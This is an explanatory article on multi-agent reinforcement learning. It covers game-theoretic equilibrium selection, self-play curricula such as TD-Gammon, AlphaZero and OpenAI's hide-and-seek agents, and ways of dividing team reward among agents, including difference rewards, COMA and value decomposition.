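# Self-play and game-theoretic reward attribution in the training of multi-agent learners

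## Games, learners and the course of training

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn at once by trial and error in a shared environment. The best-known of these programs play Go, chess, poker and video games, in several cases better than human experts. What a program learns depends on its learning algorithm, its co-players (every other agent in the game, whether opponent or partner) and the rule that turns a joint result into a reward for each agent. Self-play is one way to supply co-players. It trains an agent against, or together with, current or past copies of itself. Reward attribution concerns how much of a joint result each agent should receive, a question game theorists have worked on since the 1950s. The choices of co-players and reward rule matter because learning in many games can settle on several different outcomes, some of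 which are worse for every agent than others.

### A single learner

In its simplest form reinforcement learning involves one agent. As Murphy sets out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent observes its environment, chooses an action and gets a new observation back, over and over, while a reward function scores each step. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions; usually it gives each available action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards commonly shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

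return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state, V(s), is the average return that the policy earns from that state onwards. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return when the agent first takes action a in that state and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. If a position is worth 5 on average and one move leads to an average of 7, that move has an advantage of 2.

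A policy-gradient method treats the policy as a function with adjustable numbers inside it (the weights of a neural network, say) and repeatedly nudges those numbers in the direction that raises the expected return. In its usual form the nudge is an average, over the agent's own experience, of

A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where the second factor is the change in the weights that makes action a more probable. Actions with a positive advantage become more frequent and actions with a negative one become rarer. Q-learning, the main alternative, estimates Q from experience and then picks the action with the highest estimate.

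Policy gradient improves a policy step by step, so the result can depend on the starting policy. This weakness is tolerable with one agent because the problem has a single best attainable value and, as Garrido-Merchán points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026), one can judge a learner by how close it comes to that value. This measure is no longer available when there is a second learner.

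### Several learners at once

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ, which also depends on all the agents' actions. With only one agent, the model reduces to the ordinary single-agent problem. The important difference with several agents is that agent i's value Vᵢ depends on every agent's policy, and agent i controls only its own.

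The easiest way to train in a Markov game is to let each agent run a single-agent algorithm and treat the others as part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán shows that this is sound if the co-players' policies are frozen, because the remaining agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem and standard single-agent results apply. If the co-players are learning too, the assumption is false from the first update. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe how one player experiences the other's learning as a non-stationary environment, meaning one whose responses change over time. An estimate that some action is worth 4 can be accurate today and wrong next week although the game has not changed. Stored experience becomes outdated for the same reason, since it records outcomes under policies the co-players have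 since abandoned.

How much harm this does depends on how the agents' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, as in a team with one score. All other games are general-sum. The most important of these here are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as they do for traders in a market or drivers at a junction.

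Three terms from game theory help describe where learning might stop. An agent's best response to its co-players' policies is the policy that earns it the highest return while theirs stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. Learning can stop there because no agent can raise its return by changing its policy alone. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is better for at least one agent and worse for none. A Nash equilibrium can be Pareto-dominated, sometimes by an outcome that is better for every agent.

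An equilibrium can also consist of random choices rather than definite actions. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For any definite pair of choices, the loser would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to play heads or tails at random with equal probability. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learner restricted to definite actions cannot represent this solution and will cycle for as long as training lasts.

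### Two small games

Two games, each with one state, one step and two actions, are enough to show most of what can go wrong. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs Leibo and colleagues use. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is always the best response. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates it. If a policy-gradient learner cooperates with probability p, increasing p lowers its expected payoff by the same amount, whatever the co-player does. Because the slope of expected payoff with respect to p is −1 everywhere, the learner moves towards defection from any starting point.

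The second game is the stag hunt, with the payoffs from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001). Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this game, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If the partner hunts stag, a player gets 4 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, but if the partner hunts hare, the player gets 0 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare. The stag equilibrium Pareto-dominates the hare equilibrium because each player gets 4 instead of 3.

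A social dilemma, in the strict sense, is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Leibo and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes the stag hunt. It requires mutual cooperation to pay more than each of mutual defection, being exploited, and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. It also requires at least one motive to defect, either greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one) or fear (defecting against a defector pays more than being its victim). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. The stag hunt has only fear, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still classifies it that way. The distinction matters in practice because having a reliable partner removes fear but not greed.

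Skyrms shows that repetition can turn the first game into the second. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma above, with a 0.6 chance of another round after each one. Each chooses between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Two trigger players expect 3/0.4 = 7.5 each. A constant defector facing a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5.5, while the trigger player expects 1.5. Two constant defectors expect 2.5 each. Trigger is now the best response to trigger (7.5 against 5.5), and defection is still the best response to defection (2.5 against 1.5). Repetition has made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection is still one too, so the players still have to reach the cooperative one.

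For larger games, Leibo and colleagues estimate payoff tables by measurement. Cooperation in a game of many steps is a property of a whole policy, not a single move, so they pair cooperative and aggressive policies in every combination and enter the average returns in the table's four cells.

### Where the learners end

Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability q. Hunting stag then yields 4q on average, and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is the better choice only if q is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either expects 2 from stag and should hunt hare. Game theorists therefore call hare the risk-dominant equilibrium and stag the payoff-dominant one.

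Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, derive the threshold for any payoffs with this structure and stress that it depends on outcomes that never occur at an equilibrium. If the lone stag hunter receives 2 instead of 0, the two equilibria still yield 4 and 3, but the threshold drops from 3/4 to 1/2.

Each player learns by holding a belief about how likely the partner is to hunt stag, playing a best response to that belief, and updating it after seeing what the partner does. If both beliefs start above the threshold, both players hunt stag, and seeing this raises their beliefs further. If both start below it, neither hunts stag, and the beliefs fall further. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

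Policy gradient has the same structure, and the mixed case can be worked out by hand. Suppose two learners hunt stag with probabilities p and q, and each follows the slope of its own expected payoff in small, equal, simultaneous steps. The slope is 4q − 3 for the first learner and 4p − 3 for the second. The sum p + q therefore moves away from 3/2 at a speed proportional to its distance from 3/2, while the difference between p and q shrinks. The pair ends at stag if p + q starts above 3/2 and at hare if it starts below. Learners that start at 0.9 and 0.7 both end up hunting stag, even though the first learner's slope is negative at the start. Learners that start at 0.9 and 0.5 both end up hunting hare. If the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly, one pair in eight ends at stag.

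The second of those runs also shows non-stationarity. When the partner hunts stag with probability 0.9, hunting stag is worth 3.6, so the learner, whose own probability is 0.5, is right to hunt it more often. But because the learner still hunts stag only about half the time, the partner learns to hunt it less. Once the partner's probability falls below 0.75, hunting stag more often is no longer the learner's best response.

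A training trajectory is the sequence of policies that a learner passes through, together with the equilibrium at which it ends. Equilibrium selection is the question of which of several equilibria a learning process reaches. Proofs that a method converges often leave this question open. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) start from the established result that policy gradient settles at a stable Nash equilibrium if it begins close enough to one. They ask how often it begins close enough to the right one. In their version of the stag hunt, ordinary policy gradient reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of the 441 starting points on a grid. That share differs from one in eight because the size of the favourable region depends on the payoffs and on how the policy's weights translate into probabilities,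 so such percentages don't transfer reliably from one experiment to another.

Noise can override the influence of the starting point. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and usually, but not always, picks the better one. Garrido-Merchán computes the long-run behaviour of this rule in a stag hunt that differs from the one above only in paying the lone stag hunter 1. With a lot of noise, the pair spends 26% of its time at stag and 43% at hare. With very little noise, it spends 99.995% at hare, wherever it began. More data or a larger network would not help, because the rule is working correctly when it favours the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's mistakes. A different rule can change the outcome. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a two-stage stag hunt in which log-linear learning selects hare as the noise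 vanishes and a rule tailored to seek Pareto-dominant outcomes selects stag.

The problem can also arise when agents have common interests. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents with three actions each and a shared payoff. The payoff is 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. It is −20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. While its partner is still exploring at random, a learner averages −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second and 1.33 from the third. Both learners therefore drift to the third action and receive 4, although they could receive 10 by both choosing the first.

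### Four things a designer can change

Researchers who want learners to end somewhere better disagree about where to intervene.

Self-play researchers change the co-players because they expect a good supply of opponents and partners to help a learner improve through an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that interacting learners create for one another without a designer. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) present self-play as a remedy for some of the instability of multi-agent training.

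Designers of cooperative teams change how they divide credit so that each agent's reward reflects its own contribution and not only the team's performance. For the learning signal, Garrido-Merchán prefers the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contributions, to division rules based on what each subgroup could earn by leaving.

Peysakhovich and Lerer locate the problem in the incentives, and they change the payoffs so that an agent's reward depends partly on its partner's. Advocates of reward transfer, in which one agent gives part of its reward to another, share this diagnosis.

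Shcherbinin and colleagues left the game unchanged and used opponent shaping, in which each learner's update accounts for its effect on what the co-player will learn next. With this change, the share of starting points that led to the stag outcome rose from 27.0% to 42.6%.

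## The case for self-play: opponents as the curriculum

A learner needs tasks that it sometimes completes and sometimes fails, because constant success doesn't show it what to improve and constant failure doesn't show it what works. The tasks must also get harder as it improves. A designer can write a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks, but this takes a lot of work and good guesses about what the learner will find hard. In a competitive game, a copy of the learner can provide the right difficulty without a designer, because it is exactly as strong as the learner and improves whenever the learner does. Advocates argue that if the game is rich enough, the learner can keep improving well past the level of anyone who could have written the curriculum.

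### The self-play loop

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, reduce self-play to a short loop:

1. Start with an agent, usually a neural network with random weights.
2. Freeze a copy of the agent as its opponent.
3. Train the agent until it beats the copy by some margin.
4. Replace the opponent with a copy of the improved agent and go back to step 3.

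Step 3 can use any method of improvement, including policy gradient and simulated evolution. Many programs blur the steps by using one network for both sides and updating it after every batch of games. Many also use older copies of the network as occasional opponents, because an agent can forget how to beat strategies it no longer faces.

The self-play loop relies on the game being roughly transitive, meaning that a single strength score can rank the players. In such a game, an agent that beats the latest copy of itself will also beat the earlier ones. This does not hold in cyclic games such as rock-paper-scissors.

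### Why an equal opponent gives the strongest signal

Balduzzi and colleagues explain the value of an equal opponent with the Elo model, the rating system used in chess. If the learner's rating exceeds its opponent's by d points, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd))

where α sets the scale. This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope is αP(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. Since a learner improves by following the slope of its expected result, a flat curve leaves it with almost nothing to follow.

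On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The formula then gives these values:

| Learner's lead in rating points | Chance of winning | Rise in that chance from one more rating point | Slope compared with an equal opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.144 percentage points | 100% |
| 200 | 76% | 0.105 percentage points | 73% |
| 800 | 99% | 0.0056 percentage points | 4% |

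A lead of 200 points does little harm, but at 800 points the gradient has nearly vanished. Larger steps do not make up for this, because the learner estimates the gradient from a limited number of games whose results are partly luck. By the same formula, detecting a given small improvement takes about 25 times as many games at a lead of 800 points as against an equal opponent.

The curve is symmetric, so an opponent 800 points stronger is just as unhelpful. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin et al., 2024) makes this point about training a beginner directly against a grandmaster. The beginner would never win and so would never receive a reward to learn from.

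In the Elo model, the opponent's strength affects the size of the gradient but not its direction, because whatever raises the learner's rating helps against every opponent. The argument therefore shows that self-play is fast when a single rating captures everything that matters. It does not show this for games in which the best way to improve depends on the opponent.

### From checkers to AlphaZero

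Programmers used self-play long before anyone set out this argument. Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by a weighted sum of features, such as the balance of pieces. The program could play both sides of a game, which Samuel found especially good in the early stages of learning.

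*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that relied much more heavily on self-play. A single neural network estimated the outcome of each position and chose the moves for both sides. After each move, the learning rule shifted the network's previous estimate towards its new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. The weights were random at first, so early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. The network still learned basic tactics within a few thousand games.

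Tesauro's Neurogammon, a backgammon program that preceded TD-Gammon, learned from records of expert games and used hand-designed features of the board. A self-play network given only the raw board position matched it after 200,000 games. With the hand-designed features added, TD-Gammon surpassed every earlier program. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading human players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Backgammon may be unusually well suited to self-play, though, because the dice keep leading even two identical players into new positions.

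DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go, which involve no dice. It combines self-play with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a position and concentrates on the promising ones. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, the search improves these moves, and the network then trains on the resulting games. The network thus has both an opponent at its own level and a target slightly better than its current play.

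The same account reports that AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program, rediscovered several standard sequences that human experts play and later dropped some of them for new variations. AlphaZero's preferred chess openings also shifted during training. Leibo and colleagues presume that the programs had found the discarded strategies to be inferior. The shifts alone don't show this, because a program cycling through the same strategies would also change its openings. But AlphaZero's sacrifices of pieces for position have since influenced how human professionals play, which suggests that its training did produce real improvements.

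### Challenges from rivals and from inside the group

Leibo and colleagues build a general theory on cases like these. They begin with a one-player version of Go in which the aim is to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and a player who discovers this has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns this into ordinary Go, which people have studied for millennia.

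Researchers who train single agents must keep building new environments to get more learning. Leibo and colleagues call the difficulty of producing enough interesting environments the "problem problem", and they propose that interacting agents can solve it by creating problems for one another.

Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as any change in how well one policy does compared with others. When a rival learns to counter an agent's main strategy, that strategy loses value and the agent's best response changes. The agent then meets new situations by continuing to pursue reward, which they call "exploration by exploitation". A single agent in a fixed environment usually has to give up some reward to try actions that look worse, and it may never find a complicated behaviour by chance. Among rivals, pursuing reward can itself push a learner out of a mediocre strategy.

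Competitors create challenges from outside, which the theory calls exogenous, and these can build into an arms race. The race is not guaranteed to produce progress, because the same few challenges may keep recurring.

Challenges can also come from inside a group whose members must cooperate. The theory calls these endogenous. A fishing community does best if everyone limits their catch, but each member gains by taking more. One remedy is to sanction those who overfish, but imposing sanctions is a burden that each member would prefer someone else to take on.

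The new dilemma arises when the players in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma must decide whether to pay for a watchman who fines every defector 2. With the fine, defecting yields 2 instead of 4 against a cooperator and −1 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperating still yields 3 and 0, so both players do better by cooperating, and each earns 3 before paying for the watchman. If the watchman costs 2.5 and the players split the bill, each ends up with 1.75. If only one pays, that player gets 0.5 and the other gets 3. If neither pays, there is no watchman and each gets 1. Refusing to pay is the best response either way (3 against 1.75, or 1 against 0.5), so the decision to pay is a second prisoner's dilemma.

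Leibo and colleagues argue that this pattern repeats, because a rule that makes people contribute to enforcement needs enforcing too. The resulting series of dilemmas is an autocurriculum for the group. One objection is that enforcement may be cheap. If a watchman costs only 1, a player would rather pay for him alone and keep 2 than go without one and get 1, so at least one player has reason to pay. Leibo and colleagues accept that monitoring is sometimes cheap, as with the use of farmland, but say it is expensive for many shared resources. They add that coordinating a group of punishers is also costly, and that relying on reputation gives cheats a reason to fake a good one.

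The evidence from learning agents covers only the start of such a series. Leibo and colleagues cite simulations in which some agents learned to sanction others who over-exploited a shared resource, and call these results hints of emergent institutions. They cite no simulation that went through several rounds of dilemma and solution. They also doubt that autocurricula alone are enough for innovations to accumulate, and suggest that humans escaped repeating cycles because of their long cultural memory. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, later went further and argued that arms races in two-player zero-sum games eventually stop producing new experience.

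### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), which trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a space with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. They saw whatever was in their line of sight within a 135-degree cone in front of them, and range sensors measured the distance to surrounding surfaces.

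A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At every step after that, each hider received a reward of 1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for straying too far outside the play area. No reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

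All the agents used copies of one network, which Baker and colleagues trained by self-play with a policy-gradient method. Six stages of strategy followed.

| Stage | Team with the new strategy | What it does | Episodes of training by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Seekers chase and hiders flee | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them to form a shelter | About 25 million |
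| Ramp use | Seekers | Bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building | Later (no count given) |

These counts are rounded. In a separate measurement with the standard settings, ramp defence took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours.

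Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing surprised them because it exploits a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it. Hiders could counter it by locking every box, but their average reward kept falling after they learned to do so, probably because teams of one or two often lacked the time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three 36% more, so the shared team reward led to some division of labour.

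The result supports the central claim of the self-play view. Nobody told the agents to build shelters or remove ramps, and each strategy became worthwhile only because of what the other team had learned. The autocurriculum determined the order in which strategies emerged, but the designers' choice of environment and training setup limited which ones could. With one agent per team and no walls, only two stages appeared. Agents trained on batches a quarter of the standard size or smaller never learned ramp defence. Neither did agents trained on the same computing budget with a value estimator that was limited to the agents' own observations. Baker and colleagues also think this environment has no further stages.

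Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills were useful outside the game. They continued training the network on five new single-agent tasks and compared it with two others, one trained from scratch and one first trained with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited.

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
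| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as from scratch, reached slightly more slowly |

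The result on shelter construction was weak even though the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Later training also added little on the two building tasks, where a network from the first stage, before any use of tools, did about as well as the later ones. It helped more on lock and return, which tests navigation and memory, where a network from the last stage did 20% better than one from the first. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's way of perceiving its surroundings carried over, but that its skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse. Hide-and-seek is therefore good evidence that competition can produce complex strategies, but much weaker evidence that it produces general abilities.

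### When one agent sets goals for another

Not every useful task is a contest. Moving a block to a particular place has no natural opponent, but self-play can add one. In the asymmetric self-play of Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, an agent called Alice acts for a while and then stops. A second agent, Bob, has to reach the state where Alice stopped or, in another version, return the environment to the state where Alice began. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

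Alice: c × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −c × t_B

where c is a constant that sets the scale. Alice profits when Bob is slow but pays for every step of her own. Suppose the two have 80 steps between them and Bob fails, in which case the rule counts all the remaining steps as Bob's. A 10-step task then earns Alice 60c, and a 30-step task only 20c. Alice does best by finding the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.

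Sukhbaatar and colleagues also prove that, at equilibrium, Bob knows the shortest route between any two states. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and no randomness in its moves, where games can start from any state and Bob has to repeat Alice's journey. Alice must earn nothing at equilibrium, because any positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could gain by taking a shorter route. But if Bob were slower than necessary on any task, Alice could earn a positive reward by demonstrating that task by the shortest route. Bob must therefore take the shortest route on every task. The proof does not show that two learning agents will reach this equilibrium.

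In experiments, the method produced increasingly complex tasks. In a maze with a light, a key and a door, Alice at first touched no objects, then set tasks that involved one, two and finally three as training went on. This practice helped Bob learn separate target tasks, including one from the video game StarCraft, in fewer attempts. Replacing Alice with an agent that acted at random made learning much worse in the simplest test, so it mattered that Alice adapted. However, the comparisons count only attempts at the target task and leave out the self-play games.

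*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm. Alice rearranged objects on a table, and Bob had to reproduce the arrangement from the same starting point. Alice received a small bonus for setting a valid goal, plus 5 if Bob failed to achieve it. In a fifth of the games, one of them faced an older version of the other. Bob learned to push, flip, pick up and stack blocks without training on the test tasks. Networks trained directly on those tasks failed without a curriculum, and even with the full set of hand-designed curricula they could not pick up or stack blocks.

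Competition was only part of the reason. Whenever Bob failed, Plappert and colleagues also trained him to imitate what Alice had just done. Without this imitation, Bob failed every test task. The networks with hand-designed curricula had no Alice to imitate, so comparing them with Bob does not isolate the benefit of an adaptive curriculum. It does show a second advantage of using another agent to set goals, since every goal comes with a demonstration of how to reach it.

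The arrangement also limits Bob to practising what Alice manages to do. *It Takes Four to Tango* (Du, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) notes that this wastes many early games on simple, repetitive goals. Its method separates proposing goals from solving them, using two learners and two goal generators. Each generator's reward is the amount by which its own learner outscores the other on the goals it proposes, so a goal that is trivial or impossible for both learners earns nothing. In the paper's tests on simulated control tasks, the four-player version handled unfamiliar goals better than earlier methods, including Alice and Bob with imitation.

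A more basic challenge to the self-play view is that finding tasks at the edge of a learner's ability may not require a second player. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020) train several value estimates side by side and pick the goals on which they disagree most. The estimates are all high for easy goals and all low for hopeless ones, so they differ most on the goals in between. On most of the 16 robot and maze tasks in the main comparison, the method learned from fewer attempts than the alternatives, and it also beat asymmetric self-play on two further navigation tasks. But it chooses from a range of goals that a designer has already defined, whereas the agents in hide-and-seek learned to lock the ramps without anyone having specified that as a goal.

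## The case for paying each agent for its contribution

Even with good opponents, designers must still decide how to reward the members of a team. The hiders in hide-and-seek had a shared reward, meaning that every agent on the team received the same amount, so a hider that had locked both ramps earned exactly as much as one that had stood behind a wall all game. A shared reward is attractive because an agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's. But it gives each agent little information about its own part in the result, and it rewards idle agents too. Advocates of credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent or action contributed to a result, keep the team's objective and change only the reward that each agent learns from.

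### A signal buried in noise

Suppose each of 100 agents works or idles with equal probability, and the team reward is the number of agents who work. An agent raises the reward by 1 when it works, while the choices of the other 99 vary the reward with a standard deviation of about 5. An agent that compares its working rounds with its idle ones needs about 400 rounds to measure the value of working with a standard error of 0.5, compared with 12 rounds in a team of 4. During those 400 rounds, the other agents may learn something that changes the value.

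Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), describe the problem with a shared reward as one of signal and noise, and compare such a reward to paying employees in stock options. The options tie everyone's pay to the company's success, but they work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

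Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for an agent's reward. Let z be the joint action of all agents, G(z) the team's objective and gᵢ(z) the reward of agent i. The reward is aligned (their word is "factored") if, whenever agent i alone changes its action, gᵢ rises exactly when G rises. The reward is learnable if it responds strongly to agent i's own action and weakly to everyone else's:

learnability = (sensitivity of gᵢ to agent i's action) / (sensitivity of gᵢ to the other agents' actions)

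A shared reward is perfectly aligned, but its learnability falls as the team grows. Selfish rewards tend to be learnable but poorly aligned. For example, each router in a network can easily learn to send data along whichever path looks quickest, but together the routers create bottlenecks, and adding a new link can even slow the network down. Wolpert and Tumer point out that a reward cannot in general be both aligned and completely free of noise from the other agents, so they look for the most learnable of the aligned rewards.

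### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Their solution is the difference reward, which is the team reward minus what it would have been had this agent been absent or taken a default action:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by the default)

The second term depends on what the other agents do but not on what agent i does. If agent i changes its action while the others keep theirs, this term stays the same, so Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. The difference reward is therefore aligned whatever default the designer picks. It is also less noisy, because the other agents' choices usually affect both terms similarly. In the team of 100, the noise disappears, and an agent gets 1 for working and 0 for idling. Some noise remains when the agents' contributions interact.

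Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on 60 agents that each decide when to visit a bar. In the simplest version, each agent picks one night of the week, and a night with y visitors adds y × e^(−y/3) to the team reward. A night adds the most when it has three visitors. An even spread over seven nights gives a total of about 3.4, while the best arrangement, with three visitors on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, gives 6.6.

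The difference reward, with staying at home as the default, keeps this odd arrangement stable. Each of the three visitors on a good night earns 0.077, because the night would be worth slightly less with two. The 42 agents on the crowded night earn almost exactly zero, and none would gain by moving to a good night, where a fourth visitor would earn −0.049. An agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night to calculate its reward, because the terms for the other six nights cancel.

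The experiments covered six versions, in which agents attended between one and six nights a week, and the shared reward did poorly in all of them. Results also depended on the default action. Staying at home worked well, though slightly less so when agents had to attend many nights. Attending every night did badly when agents had to attend only a few. An "average" default, in which an agent fractionally attends every night, gave the best results in all six versions. The formula still works with this default, even though no agent could actually attend that way.

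The difference reward Dᵢ differs from G only by an amount that agent i cannot affect. This keeps the two rewards aligned, but it also means that they have the same equilibria in a one-step game and, on average, push a policy-gradient learner in the same direction. Difference rewards make learning more efficient by reducing noise, but they largely don't change which equilibrium learners reach. In the first section's three-action game, learners would still end up with the payoff of 4 instead of 10.

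In games with many steps, an agent's early action can change later states and its teammates' later actions, and the subtracted term then depends on the agent. Wolpert and Tumer's general definition therefore resets everything that the agent's action affected. In their bar experiments, they simplified this by assuming that one agent's actions do not affect what the others do.

### Comparing an action with the agent's own average

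Instead of one fixed default, a designer can subtract the average over everything the agent might have done:

AUᵢ = G(z) − Σ πᵢ(a) × G(z with agent i's action replaced by a)

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions a, weighted by their probabilities. Wolpert and Tumer call this the aristocrat utility and derive, under some approximations, that it is the most learnable of all difference rewards.

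Rewarding an agent for how much its action improves on its own average has a practical flaw, called a self-consistency problem. Suppose that, given what the other agents are doing, action A produces a team reward of 10 and action B produces 4. An agent that picks each half the time has an average of 7, so A earns 3 and B earns −3. Once the agent has learned to pick A 90% of the time, the average is 9.4 and A earns only 0.6. The reward for the same action in the same circumstances has shrunk because the agent learned, so any estimates it stored of its actions' values are out of date. Comparing each action with a fixed default of B avoids this, since A then always earns 6.

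Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, found another way round the flaw. Their method, COMA, trains a single critic, a network that estimates the team's action value Q(s, a) from the joint action of all agents. Agent i's policy-gradient update then uses the advantage

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′)

This has the same form as the aristocrat utility, and the subtracted baseline still shifts as the policy changes. It does no harm in a policy gradient because its average effect on the update is zero. If b is the baseline, its expected contribution is

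b × Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b × ∇ Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

since the probabilities always sum to 1.

COMA also reduces the computation needed for difference rewards. Computing them in a simulator takes a separate counterfactual run for every agent. A critic can estimate the alternatives without running them, but the credit is then only as accurate as those estimates. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as a difference reward computed with a learned critic rather than a model of the environment.

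Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) object in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that COMA's updates may never reach the best joint policy, because COMA measures each action against the team's current behaviour rather than its best behaviour. They are right, but a shared reward has the same weakness, for the reason given above.

### Letting the credit come out of a sum

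Value decomposition assigns credit to individual agents without an explicit counterfactual. VDN, the simplest version, gives each agent its own action value Qᵢ and trains the sum Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ to predict the team's return. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ. Maximising each term maximises the sum, so the agents can maximise the team's predicted return without communicating. QMIX replaces the sum with a network that can combine the values in more complicated ways, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's predicted return.

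This restriction prevents the methods from representing some games, as Garrido-Merchán shows with a two-agent example. The team earns 8 if both agents choose the first action, 0 if both choose the second and −12 if they differ. The second agent's better action depends on what the first agent does, but QMIX has to rank the second agent's actions the same way in both cases, so it cannot represent the game. VDN's closest fit is wrong by 8 in all four cells, and more data would not improve it.

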